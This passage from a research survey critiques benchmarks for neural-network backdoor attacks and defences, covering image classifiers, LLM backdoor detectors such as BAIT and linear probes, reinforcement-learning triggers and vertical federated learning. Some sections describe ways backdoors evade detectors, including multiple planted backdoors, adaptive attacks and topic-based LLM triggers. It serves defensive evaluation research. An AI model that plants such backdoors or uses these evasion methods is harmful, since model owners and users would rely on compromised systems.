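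The other default is how BackdoorBench chooses the amount of pruning for ANP. It tries several amounts and keeps the one with the lowest attack success on triggered test images, within a limit on lost accuracy. A real defender does not have those images. When Xu and colleagues instead chose the most pruning that stayed within the accuracy limit, ANP's tare on BadNets rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points. The default had made ANP look much less harmful to clean models than it would be for a defender using that rule.

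### Checks before trusting a default

These checks would have revealed most of the problems above, and the first three need no new training:

1. Compare the clean accuracy of all victims that use the same network and dataset. If one attack's victims are several points below the others or below a clean model, find out why before testing any defence.
2. Print the learning rate for every epoch. Compare the milestones with the length of the run, and adjust them whenever the run gets shorter.
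3. Compare the configuration with the inventors' code, including the number of epochs. A copied value can be wrong when another setting has changed.
4. Look at the signed change in clean accuracy as well as the combined rating, and treat an unexpected gain as a reason to test the defence on clean models.
5. Run the defence on several never-poisoned twins. If that is too expensive, use clean models with the same network and training recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, a single substitute gave average errors of 0.12 to 0.68 points, small enough to reveal a false gain of two points but not to measure a tare of 0.13.
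6. Check what information the defence uses to choose its settings. If it needs triggered images or knowledge of the attack, replace that rule with one that a defender could follow.
7. Recalculate any average without the suspect attacks. If the conclusion changes, as it did for TSBD, report the attacks separately and retrain the suspect victims before making a claim about the average.

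## Attacks and test conditions that image libraries leave out

Retraining WaNet on a better schedule corrects its results, but a detector can also look too strong because the library lacks an attack that would defeat it. Pang and colleagues acknowledged when they published TrojanZoo that it left out newer attacks and mainly tested attacks on victims who reuse a backdoored pre-trained model. Their experiments also used popular architectures and one fixed split between training and test images. The table shows how far current frameworks have closed these gaps.

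| Limit stated for TrojanZoo | TrojanZoo now | BackdoorBench | BackdoorBox | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer attacks missing | Adds Input-Aware Dynamic, but has no recorded change since August 2024 | 20 attacks in the 2024 paper, 16 on the project page | 13 attacks in the 2023 paper | Partly closed |
| Mainly reused pre-trained models | Adds a template for clean-label attacks | 12 attacks that change only the data | 9 attacks that change only the data | Closed for poisoned data |
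| Popular architectures only | Published results for three families of convolutional network | Eight architectures, including a vision transformer | Users can supply their own | Partly closed |
| One fixed data split | No published test of other splits | Downloads contain fixed training and test sets | Users can supply their own data | Open |

The numbers for BackdoorBench need checking before use. Wu and colleagues list TaCT, Adap-Blend, BELT and Marksman among their 20 attacks, but in November 2025 the BackdoorBench project page named none of these four, though the code may still contain them. The page also omits AEVA, so Neural Cleanse is the only model-level detector it names.

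The data split matters because most detectors need some clean images. If the images in one split happen to suit a detector, it gets the same advantage in every test that uses that split.

Pang and colleagues mentioned knowledge distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, as another way for a backdoor to spread. Wu and colleagues' classification of attacks has no category for it.

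### How a missing attack changes a detector's score

Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, so a filter for wrongly labelled training images does not catch them. Wu and colleagues mark five of their 20 attacks as clean-label in a table, but in the text they describe one of the five, Marksman, as changing labels.

Some attacks use a sample-specific trigger, which differs from image to image. Wu and colleagues classify six attacks as sample-specific, including WaNet, which applies the same warp to every image but changes different pixels in each. Neural Cleanse searches for one mask and pattern that work on all images, so it may not find an unusually small mask when each image needs its own trigger. STRIP may also miss an attack if the trigger stops working once its image is blended with another.

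A trigger stamped by software is usually identical in every image, but a physical trigger, such as the sticky note that Gu and colleagues put on a stop sign, varies in size, angle and lighting from photograph to photograph. A detector that does well on stamped triggers may therefore fail on physical ones, though the variation may also make the backdoor work less often.

A source-specific backdoor works only on images from certain classes. If a trigger in a ten-class model affects only one source class, and the classes are equally common, it redirects one in nine of the images outside the target class, or about 11%. Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger that works on about 99% of images, and the planted one falls well below that rate. TaCT is a source-specific attack, and Pang and colleagues listed its paper among the work missing from TrojanZoo.

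A detector that looks for outliers can miss backdoors when one model contains several of them. In the earlier example of ten mask sizes, the backdoored class has a mask of size 25 and an anomaly index of 2.5. If the attacker also plants backdoors in the classes with masks of 36, 40 and 42, and these masks shrink to 25, the median stays at 50 but the median absolute deviation rises from 10 to 15. All four backdoored classes then have an index of 1.67, below the usual cut-off of 2.

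TrojanZoo covers one attack that changes the architecture, Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor, which adds a module and leaves the original weights unchanged. No model-level detector gave it a mean index above 0.89. Neural Cleanse's average index is 2.15 over TrojanZoo's eight attacks and 2.45 without this one. But all five mitigation methods cut the attack's success rate by more than 87 percentage points, and a defender who knows what layers the network should have can look for the extra module.

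### Sixteen backdoors in one network

A 2024 competition combined several of these conditions. According to Reese and colleagues, its organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet. Four triggers were small pictures pasted onto the image, and four restyled the whole image to resemble a texture such as wood grain. The other eight were everyday objects, such as a fork or a chair. Four of the 16 backdoors were source-specific, including one in which a green star made the model label wallets as orangutans.

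The TrojAI evaluation team entered a method called FEUD, which reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words and uses an image generator to make the reconstruction more recognisable. The organisers showed its output to 100 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options. The table gives averages for the 12 triggers with reported results.

| Kind of trigger | Attack success rate | People who recognised FEUD's version |
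|---|---|---|
| Pasted picture | 92% to 98% | 59% |
| Style of the whole image | 82% to 100% | 12.5% |
| Everyday object | 31% to 43% | 63% |

On average, people identified the style triggers from FEUD's versions no more often than if they had guessed among the eight options (12.5%), even though those backdoors worked very reliably. The object triggers worked less than half the time but were the easiest to recognise. FEUD's developers had designed it for pasted triggers, and the test included only four triggers of each kind, all in one model. The results still show how much a score for trigger recovery can depend on which triggers a library contains.

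### When the attacker knows the defence

Pang and colleagues adapted the IMC attack separately to one defence from each of TrojanZoo's four groups: manifold projection, adversarial retraining, STRIP and ABS. All four defences became much less effective. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, the adapted attack's success rate against manifold projection was 80 points higher than ordinary IMC's, and the adapted attack cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 points. Adaptation worked better with larger triggers.

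Pang and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks could evade most existing defences. Their evidence covers four defences and one attack, so "most" is an extrapolation. They also adapted the attack to one defence at a time and did not test combinations of defences. A defender who combines STRIP with ABS might catch an attack designed to evade only one of them.

In the paper's abstract, Pang and colleagues are too optimistic about another kind of defence, writing that using model interpretability "significantly improves defense robustness". To support this, they compared heatmaps from one clean model and one backdoored model on 100 pairs of images. For the target class, the heatmaps of clean and triggered images differed by 8.52% in the backdoored model and 0.12% in the clean model. This is promising, but they did not test a complete defence, and they acknowledge that an attacker might adapt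 to it.

A fixed library tends to overstate a defence's strength because the inventor can adjust the defence to the library's attacks, but the attacks do not change in response. Adding an attack can also only worsen a defence's worst result or leave it unchanged, so its worst result against all possible attackers would be no better than its worst result in the library.

A framework can make adaptive testing easier by letting an attack call the defence's code during training. Its maintainers can also ask for an adaptive test with each new defence, preferably by someone other than the inventor, and record how much computing time the attacker used. TrojanZoo has the modular code for this, but its project page gives a command only for ordinary IMC, not for the four adapted versions. The adaptive options in its examples are for a different problem, small input changes that fool a model without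 a backdoor.

Pang and colleagues recommend testing a defence against progressively stronger attacks. In TrojanZoo, a tester could start with BadNets, continue with TrojanNN and IMC, and finish with an attack adapted to the defence. If the defence fails an early step, the tester can stop there.

No framework can prove that a defence will withstand every adaptive attack. An adaptive attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attacker did not try hard enough, and this ambiguity also limits what Abad and colleagues' count of adaptive tests can show. Once a library includes an adapted attack, it becomes another fixed attack, and researchers can tune new defences against it.

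### Measuring stealth in three places

Attack success rate and clean accuracy do not show how well an attack hides. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured the traces that backdoors leave, which they call footprints, in three "spaces":

- Input space: how much the trigger changes the image.
- Feature space: how clearly the network's internal representations of triggered images differ from those of clean images.
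- Parameter space: whether the backdoor depends on a few identifiable channels, the parts of a convolutional layer that each respond to a particular pattern.

The main comparison used ResNet18 to test ten attacks on four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette). Nine attacks ran at two poisoning rates on each dataset. The tenth, DFBA, writes the backdoor directly into the weights and needs no poisoned data, so it ran once per dataset. This gave 9 × 2 × 4 + 4 = 76 configurations. Smaller tests used the convolutional network VGG16 and the transformer ViT-Small.

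The attacks use different methods to avoid detection. BPP makes small changes to an image's colours, while Adap-Patch weakens the link between the trigger and the target class so that triggered images look more like clean ones inside the network. Grond is a clean-label attack that is also designed to avoid leaving traces in the weights.

Tajalli and colleagues introduced a new measure for parameter space, the TAC-UCLC Product (TUP). For one channel, it is:

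TUP = (R_b / R_c) × U

R_b is how much the trigger changes the channel's activity in the backdoored model, and R_c is the same change in a clean model. U is an upper limit on how strongly the channel can influence later layers. If R_b is 6, R_c is 2 and U is 5, the channel's TUP is 15. The study's reported value is the average TUP over all channels in the last convolutional layer.

The next table shows one measure from each space for six attacks on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Image change is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Feature separation is the silhouette score, which is near 1 when triggered and clean images form separate groups and near 0 when they overlap. In all three columns, lower values mean a smaller footprint.

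| Attack | Attack success rate | Image change | Feature separation | TUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 2.84 | 0.507 | 16.2 |
| BPP | 99.8% | 0.53 | 0.500 | 21.0 |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 1.42 | 0.382 | 9.30 |
| Narcissus | 100% | 9.98 | 0.491 | 2.15 |
| Grond | 92.9% | 1.62 | 0.435 | 1.87 |
| Adap-Patch | 30.1% | 6.77 | 0.254 | 8.38 |

BPP changes the image least but has the highest TUP, about 11 times Grond's. Narcissus changes the image 19 times as much as BPP, but its TUP is about a tenth as high. An attack like BPP, whose trigger people cannot see, can therefore still leave traces in the weights that a defender could find.

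To check whether this pattern was general, Tajalli and colleagues calculated the correlations between different measures' rankings of the attacks within each dataset, then averaged them. A correlation of 1 means two measures rank the attacks in the same order, 0 means their rankings are unrelated and −1 means their rankings are reversed.

| Measures compared | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
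| Two input measures | 0.69 |
| Two feature measures | 0.61 |
| Two parameter measures | 0.50 |
| Input and feature | −0.09 |
| Input and parameter | −0.28 |
| Feature and parameter | 0.42 |

The size of the change to the image is therefore almost unrelated to the footprint in feature space, and smaller changes tend to go with a slightly larger footprint in parameter space. Overall, BPP had the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch in feature space and Grond in parameter space. Grond was the most balanced attack, but it still ranked near the middle in its worst space.

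Failed attacks complicate these results, because a backdoor that does not work may leave few traces. Fifteen of the 76 configurations had a success rate below 60%. Removing them did not change the winner in any space, nor did removing the 25 below 80%. But Adap-Patch had only two of its eight configurations left after the first cut and one after the second, so its win in feature space is much less certain than BPP's in input space. The 76 configurations also come from only ten attacks, so they are not all independent.

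The poisoning rate can matter as much as the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, the silhouette score of Narcissus was 0.491 at a poisoning rate of 5% but −0.007 at 0.3%, where the attack still succeeded 98.9% of the time. A paper that reported only the lower rate could make Narcissus seem almost invisible in feature space. The trigger was also weaker in the poisoned CIFAR-10 training images, where it changed each pixel by up to 0.063 of the brightness range, than in test images, where it changed each pixel by up to 0.188. This makes poisoned images harder to filter out of training data than out of test inputs.

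TUP has a weakness too, because it averages over all the channels and so dilutes the signal from DFBA, which uses only one channel in each layer. Two older parameter measures detect DFBA easily. On CIFAR-10, its largest channel influence was 17.8, compared with 6.09 in a clean model. But its TUP of 10.2 is lower than that of BadNets. Tajalli and colleagues also proposed a feature measure that compares triggered images from each source class with clean images of the target class. It ranked attacks much as the silhouette score did, with a correlation of 0.78 within datasets, so it adds information mainly when triggered images form separate groups by class.

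Results for convolutional networks may not apply to transformers. On a stricter scale that compares attacks in pairs, the feature-space rankings for ResNet18 and VGG16 had a correlation of 0.73, but those for ResNet18 and ViT-Small had a correlation of only 0.35. Part of this disagreement may come from attacks that failed on the transformer, since WaNet's success rate fell from 98.5% on ResNet18 to 22.1% on ViT-Small, and BPP's fell from 99.8% to 3.5%. The parameter measures work only on convolutional channels, so the study has no parameter-space results for transformers.

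Tajalli and colleagues also compared footprints with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, after adjusting for the dataset and the attack's original success rate. Feature measures were most closely associated with the results of defences that examine features, and parameter measures with the results of defences that repair the network. No measure predicted the results of all ten defences, so evading one defence is weak evidence that an attack is stealthy in general.

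They recommend that anyone who claims broad stealth report at least one measure from each space, along with the attack success rate. BackdoorBench users need little new code for this, because the project page lists tools for image quality, maps of internal features, changes in activity caused by the trigger, and channel influence. Several of these measures require the trigger, and TUP also requires a clean reference model, so a tester can use them to describe an attack, but a defender who has only a suspect model cannot.

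### When a clean model looks backdoored

The "clean" models in a test can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A classifier of aerial photographs might learn to associate football pitches with schools, and then label a military base as a school because it has a pitch. Someone who discovered the mistake could exploit it by building a pitch. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans or, because nobody intended them, natural vulnerabilities.

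The TrojAI team looked for clean models that at least half of the research teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. It found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, over 12 rounds that included text models. The team then compared the training settings of these models with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In several rounds, the flagged models tended to have received stronger training against small, harmful changes to their inputs. In one text round, half of the flagged models had been trained on the same dataset, one of 11.

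These patterns did not appear in every round, and many models with the same settings did not confuse the detectors. The team also tested many settings at a 95% threshold, so about one in 20 would pass by chance. The analysis shows which clean models confused the detectors, but it does not establish that those models had exploitable weaknesses.

A second experiment tested directly for weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers from Round 11. For each classifier, the team designed patches to make it misclassify signs. They varied the patch's size and placed it either on the sign or in the background, making five attempts at each type of attack. Small patches on the sign most closely matched the real triggers.

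Some patches on backdoored models reproduced the planted backdoor. Among the small patches on signs with success rates above 80%, 73% of those aimed at a class with a planted trigger sent images to the same wrong class as that trigger. After the team removed patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, clean and backdoored models gave similar results, and none of the remaining small patches on signs had a success rate above 80%. The planted triggers almost always worked. Patches of random noise or plain black were much less effective than the designed ones.

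Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities did not interfere with the programme's scores. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a high success rate separated planted triggers from natural ones in Round 11. A round with more false alarms would have been a better test of whether natural weaknesses cause them, because at least half of the detectors had flagged only one of Round 11's 108 clean models. Elsewhere in the report, the organisers state that natural vulnerabilities often led to false positives, but this experiment does not establish that.

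The third study used a transformer that classifies satellite images into about 60 types of place, with an accuracy of 67%. The team checked whether its error rate changed with the time, month, location or cloud cover. For two groups of n and n′ images of the same class, with error rates p and p′ and a combined error rate q, they calculated:

z = (p − p′) / √(q(1 − q)(1/n + 1/n′))

A score far from zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when the team compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all others, and −15.5 for one group of map zones.

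A high score does not necessarily mean a large weakness, because scores also rise with the number of images. Error rates of 32% and 30% give a z of 0.31 with 100 images in each group and 3.1 with 10,000. The team also tried many time windows and map zones and kept the most extreme result for each class, which inflates the scores. The method assumes that location, season and cloud cover are unrelated, which is unlikely for real satellite images. The team describes the work as exploratory and did not test whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms.

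### When a backdoor works only sometimes

The label "backdoored" can also be uncertain. TrojAI's test sets generally excluded models whose backdoors did not work reliably, but a weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If a backdoor works 20% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Reese and colleagues tested whether detectors built for strong backdoors also find weak ones. They ran two tests, both on language models, so the results may not apply to image classifiers. The first used models that answer questions about a text. The weak backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, below the round's normal minimum of 0.75. The team ran every detector submitted up to March 2024, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

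The second test used 12 large language models in which every backdoor had a success rate below 95%, the round's normal minimum. The team ran the best detector from each research group and reported results for the top four. All four had perfectly separated clean models from those with strong backdoors, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing.

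The second test shows that a detector can score perfectly on reliable backdoors and still fail badly on less reliable ones. The two tests do not show that weak backdoors are harder to find in large language models than in smaller ones, because they used different detectors and different definitions of "weak". A backdoor with a 90% success rate would count as weak in the second test. Twelve models are also too few for a precise estimate.

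An image library has the same problem when it labels each model either clean or backdoored. A poisoned model may have a backdoor that never works, and counting it as a miss would unfairly lower the detector's score, but excluding every weak backdoor would make the detector look better than it is. There is no natural cutoff between the two labels. Some of Xu and colleagues' twins had only ten poisoned images, and even those produced a partly working backdoor.

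A tester can avoid much of this difficulty by recording two things separately for each model: whether its training data or weights were altered, and the success rate of each planted trigger. The tester can then report the detector's results for several ranges of success rate, such as below 20%, 20% to 80% and above 80%. For clean models, the tester can search for patches of the same size as the planted triggers and record the highest success rate. If a detector flags a clean model in which such a patch works 70% of the time, it has still raised a false alarm about tampering, but it may have found a weakness that the model's owner needs to fix.

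## Language models, federated learning and other systems outside image classification

TrojAI ran its tests of weak backdoors on language models, which TrojanZoo cannot handle. Pang and colleagues planned to extend TrojanZoo to text, reinforcement learning and federated learning, but these extensions have not appeared, and the project's to-do list on Ecosyste.ms does not mention them.

### From a list of classes to open-ended text

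Testing a chatbot in TrojanZoo would mean replacing almost every step of the quick-start run. Neural Cleanse needs ten searches for CIFAR-10, one per class. But a large language model (LLM) writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker can choose any text as the target. The 30,522-token vocabulary of BERT, an early language model, allows about 28 trillion three-token targets.

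The search for a trigger also fails with text. Neural Cleanse adjusts colours in small steps, guided by how each step changes the model's prediction, but words can't be adjusted in small steps. Some triggers are not fixed phrases. Reese and colleagues describe an attack in which a topic, such as computer science, activates the backdoor. Another attack needs two phrases at once, one in the user's message and one in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model.

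It is also harder to tell whether an attack on a language model worked. The TrojAI organisers trained LLMs to answer a question correctly and then slip into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training data, so a program that looked for exact wording would miss many successful attacks. The BAIT paper compares its LLM detector with five older methods, all of which scored zero on almost every model under exact matching. The paper therefore counts partial matches using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share.

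A tester can use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but the judge's mistakes then affect the measured success rate. Suppose the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly reports success in 5% of other cases. An attack that always works would score 90%, and a model with no backdoor would score 5%. TrojAI's first LLM round accepted only backdoors with a success rate above 95%, so a backdoor that always works would not qualify if this judge measured it.

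Finally, the victim models require a lot of storage and training. The 24 models in that round take up 305 gigabytes, or 12.7 gigabytes each, while the 1,583 models in the image round of February 2021 average 0.12 gigabytes. At 12.7 gigabytes each, ten victims for each of TrojanZoo's eight attacks would fill about a terabyte for a single test setting. The organisers also trained 209 models for the round but used only 24.

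### Which of TrojanZoo's measures carry over

| Measure in TrojanZoo | Use with a model that generates text |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, false-positive rate, running time | Unchanged |
| Attack rate deduction | Same formula, but depends on the new definition of success |
| Attack success rate | Needs a matching rule or a judge |
| Clean accuracy drop | Needs a score on a chosen set of tasks |
| Trade-off between success and lost accuracy | Needs both new definitions |
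| Confidence in the target or correct class | Can become the probability of one exact text, but not of a behaviour with many wordings |
| Neuron-separation ratio | Needs a choice of layer and token, and control texts |
| Anomaly index | Loses its meaning without a fixed set of classes |
| Size and overlap of trigger masks | Lose their meaning without pixels |

The anomaly index fails for a text classifier with two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. The median of two scores lies halfway between them, so both scores are equally far from it. Both therefore have an index of 1, or about 0.67 with the scaling constant, and neither class can exceed the cut-off of 2, however obvious the backdoor.

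TrojAI replaced clean accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. In the LLM mitigation round of October 2024, the entry with the best fidelity left an average attack success rate of 66% and an MMLU score of 58%. Another entry reduced attack success to 41%, but its MMLU score was 25%, no better than random guessing among four options. That damage was visible in the MMLU score, but damage to a model's longer answers could go undetected in a multiple-choice test.

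The neuron-separation ratio is harder to replace. Reese and colleagues tested a similar measure on a model that finds answers in a text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to measure how much the features overlapped between texts with and without the trigger word "playfully". At several layers the overlap was lower in the backdoored model than in a clean one. But it was also lower when they compared harmless texts with each other, so the difference was not evidence of a backdoor. TrojanZoo's image tests largely avoid this problem because each triggered image has an otherwise identical clean copy.

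The organisers got clearer results with a simpler method, training linear probes to recognise when a backdoor was active in 40 LLMs. These probes draw a straight boundary through a model's internal activity. Their median ROC-AUC at the best layer was 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the backdoor with the target text always straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere later.

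Control texts mattered here too, because without them probes did well even on the model's raw input, probably by recognising the trigger. When the clean texts ended with the last word of the trigger, probes on the raw input did no better than guessing. The probes also need examples of the trigger in action, so they can only measure backdoors that are already known.

### Frameworks and test models for text

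Two open frameworks cover backdoors in language models. OpenBackdoor (2022) is a toolkit for text classifiers. It distinguishes attackers who release a poisoned dataset from those who release a model, and measures whether poisoned sentences read naturally and keep their meaning. BackdoorLLM (2024) covers models that generate text. Its attacks poison the training data, edit the weights, or interfere with the model's internal states or written reasoning. Either framework is a better starting point for text than adapting TrojanZoo.

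TrojAI offers trained models instead of a library of attacks. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists its first text round in March 2021 and its first LLM round in April 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme produced 6,882 models in six text rounds but only 194 in three LLM rounds.

The text rounds covered sentiment classification, finding names in a text and answering questions from a passage. The triggers were words or short phrases. Readers are less likely to notice a common idiom than an odd combination of words, but users are also more likely to type one and activate the backdoor by accident. A test should therefore also count how often a backdoor activates in ordinary text, which is seldom necessary for an image trigger such as a stamped square.

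Detectors for language models needed new search methods. PICCOLO, by a team at Purdue University, represents each unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It can adjust these in small steps, as Neural Cleanse does with colours. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of the most likely words, so it need not recover the whole trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of around 0.9.

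Once teams had made such changes, they did about as well on text as in most of the image rounds. The best submissions to the five text rounds of 2021 and early 2022 had a cross-entropy of 0.252 to 0.307, compared with 0.300 to 0.324 in the four image rounds from June 2020 to February 2021. The best score in the programme's initial round, 0.160, was much better than any of these.

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained an LLM to produce one fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT adds a possible first token to the end of each of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way with high confidence each time. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, which is large but much smaller than the number of possible sentences.

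BAIT's developers tested it on 125 LLMs and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older methods. They had adapted the older methods themselves, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. BAIT's perfect score of 1.00 on TrojAI's hidden models in the April 2024 round is stronger evidence, but that round had only 12 test models. If six had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 54%.

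The round was also unusually easy. The organisers had trained fixed phrases into the models so heavily that a model often completed a phrase from its first word. For example, one model completed the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" when given "mercury". The organisers later switched to behaviours with no fixed wording, such as the advertisements. BAIT's mathematical argument assumes a fixed target text, so its perfect score does not show that it would find these behaviours.

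Reese and colleagues conclude that LLMs make traditional detection methods obsolete. That conclusion is too broad given the results of their own LLM round, but it is reasonable for triggers based on topics or context. They also say the programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents.

### When the trigger is part of the surroundings

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. There is no fixed training set to poison, so the attacker changes the rewards. In TrojAI's LavaWorld, an agent has to cross a grid to a green square without stepping in lava. When the trigger is present during training, the agent is rewarded for entering the lava instead. The printed formula rewards the agent for reaching the green square late, so this description is the better guide for rebuilding the environment.

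The LavaWorld trigger changes the numbers that the agent receives, so a real attacker would have to tamper with the signal between the sensor and the model. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) focused on triggers that can occur naturally in the agent's surroundings, and built backdoors in four environments. TrojAI also used this kind of trigger. One round used a cross of five lava squares, and another used a group of moving objects that flanked or followed a wheeled robot.

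TrojanZoo's trigger formula mixes a pattern into a single observation, so it cannot describe an attack triggered by how objects are arranged in the world. To test such an attack, a framework needs a simulator that can arrange the scene, and its success rate has to count whole episodes in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The average reward without the trigger replaces clean accuracy.

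An agent's memory can also make a backdoor harder to detect. In TrojAI's Colorful Memory environment, the trigger is a pattern of coloured walls that is out of sight by the time the agent reaches its goal. A detector like STRIP, which checks one input at a time, could find nothing unusual in what the agent sees there.

The TrojAI programme made 1,912 reinforcement-learning models in four rounds. It also provides `trojai_rl`, a package for making more, but the documentation describes the package as an early prototype that may contain errors.

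### Methods that do not move between domains

Reese and colleagues conclude that a detector that works well in one domain often fails in another. Teams could usually keep the general idea, such as reconstructing the trigger, but adapting it took significant work. They base this judgement on experience, not on an experiment that ran the same detectors in every domain.

Object detection models find and label many objects in one image. A backdoor may change an object's label, move its outline or make it disappear. A backdoor detector therefore has to consider pairs of classes and many possible positions. Existing methods, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took an average of 50 hours per model, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes.

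The Purdue team built ODSCAN for this task. It tries many positions for a few steps and continues only with the most promising. On 594 models, its accuracy averaged 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six adapted image-classification methods. The team made those adaptations itself, but running time alone would have ruled out the original methods.

Methods that look for unusual patterns in a model's weights were fast and worked best on small models with a set of similar models for comparison, but they became much less effective as models grew. A good result on a small classifier is therefore weak evidence that such a method will work on a language model.

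### Vertical federated learning: the BVBench results

Federated learning lets several organisations train a model without pooling their data. In the horizontal form, they hold the same kind of information about different people, as two hospitals might. In the vertical form, they hold different information about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer working with a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre.

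The insurer knows the task and the correct labels. For each customer, each of the other two companies converts its data into an embedding, a list of numbers, and sends it to the insurer's model. During training, the insurer sends back gradients, which each company uses to adjust its part of the system. A dishonest device maker can add a trigger to its embeddings during training and use it later to get a particular customer approved. The device maker has an advantage over most attackers because the insurer needs its input for every prediction.

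Zhao and colleagues found several faults in earlier evaluations of these attacks and defences:

- Most papers compared a new method with only a few others, and more than half provided no official code.
- Learning rates ranged from 0.001 to 0.1, and papers also used different networks and optimisers.
- Many tests split CIFAR-10 images between imaginary companies instead of using data that different parties would really hold.
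- Attack papers assumed that the attacker had inside knowledge, such as examples from the target class.
- Papers on defences designed for this setting assumed that the defender had embeddings known to be clean.

BVBench is a shared framework for running nine attacks and eight defences under the same conditions. The table shows average attack success rates for four of the attacks. The third column shows the rate for a model that assigns every input the same label, averaged over all possible target classes.

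| Dataset | Classes | Same label for every input | BackSplitVFL | LMP | LFBA | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Satellite | 4 | 25.0% | 100.0% | 69.4% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 5.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20.0% | 98.8% | 58.3% | 78.4% | 26.3% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33.3% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 40.9% |
| NUSWIDE | 2 | 50.0% | 82.0% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 55.3% |

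Success rates on datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. VILLAIN's success rates of 55.3% on NUSWIDE and 10.0% on CIFAR-10 are both close to what a model that ignores its input would score. LFBA's effectiveness does vary between datasets, since it barely exceeds what such a model would score there on KUHAR but almost always succeeds on Vehicle and NUSWIDE.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack is consistently strong. BackSplitVFL is a partial exception. It scored at least 72% on all six datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on Satellite by 9.5 points. When the attacker tried to plant backdoors for all four classes at once, the attack worked only for the most common class.

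Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, but VILLAIN, LFBA and another attack had low results on that dataset in BVBench. The BVBench team attributes this to testing the attacks under equal conditions, but it changed both the settings and, for some methods, the code. The team contacted the attacks' inventors when results did not match, which is good practice but does not rule out mistakes in the new code. VILLAIN's inventors used a different network from several of the other groups, so running BVBench's version of VILLAIN with the original network, optimiser and learning rate would help to separate the effects of the settings from those of the code.

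Chance also had a large effect. In one run on the Vehicle data, the success rate of the BAEVFL attack fell from 100% to zero within two epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. A paper that reported only the final model could therefore have given a success rate of either 100% or zero, depending on when training stopped.

The defences did no better overall. This table shows results on Vehicle, averaged over all attacks and target classes. The last column is the share of triggered inputs that received their correct label.

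| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Triggered inputs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 73.7% | 35.7% |
| VFLIP | 22.4% | 33.6% | 21.3% |
| VFLMonitor | 62.5% | 29.0% | 31.8% |
| GBD | 81.1% | 37.6% | 32.1% |
| Gradient noise | 82.7% | 57.2% | 53.7% |

VFLIP appears to have ruined the model. Clean accuracy was low, and the attack success rate of 33.6%, about half the rate with no defence, is roughly what a three-class model would score by always giving the same answer. GBD also halved attack success, with little loss of accuracy, but slightly fewer triggered inputs received the right label than with no defence. Gradient noise, which disturbs the corrections sent to the other companies, stopped fewer attacks but restored the most correct answers, so an insurer that cares about correct decisions might prefer it on this dataset. On PTB-XL, however, gradient noise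 reduced clean accuracy from 41.9% to 14.2%.

Results were better on NUSWIDE, where the model defended by VFLMonitor had a clean accuracy of 76.7% and classified 73.2% of triggered inputs correctly. The claim that no defence achieves all its goals is therefore true across the datasets but too strong for NUSWIDE alone.

Zhao and colleagues argue that no existing attack is practical, because a company that only supplies data would not know the task or the labels. This may understate the risk. A device maker that works with an insurer could guess the task, and one of its employees could apply for a policy to obtain a labelled example. The VILLAIN attack needs only one example from the target class. The benchmark covers only neural networks that choose a single label and does not test horizontal federated learning.

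### What an image result is worth elsewhere

BVBench can be used to check how well a ranking of attacks on small images holds for other data. The next table shows rank correlations with CIFAR-10, calculated from the success rates of all nine attacks. A value of 1 means the attacks rank in the same order as on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Kind of data | Rank correlation with CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Images | 0.88 |
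| KUHAR | Tables | 0.60 |
| NUSWIDE | Tables | 0.50 |
| PTB-XL | Several kinds | 0.48 |
| Vehicle | Tables | 0.25 |

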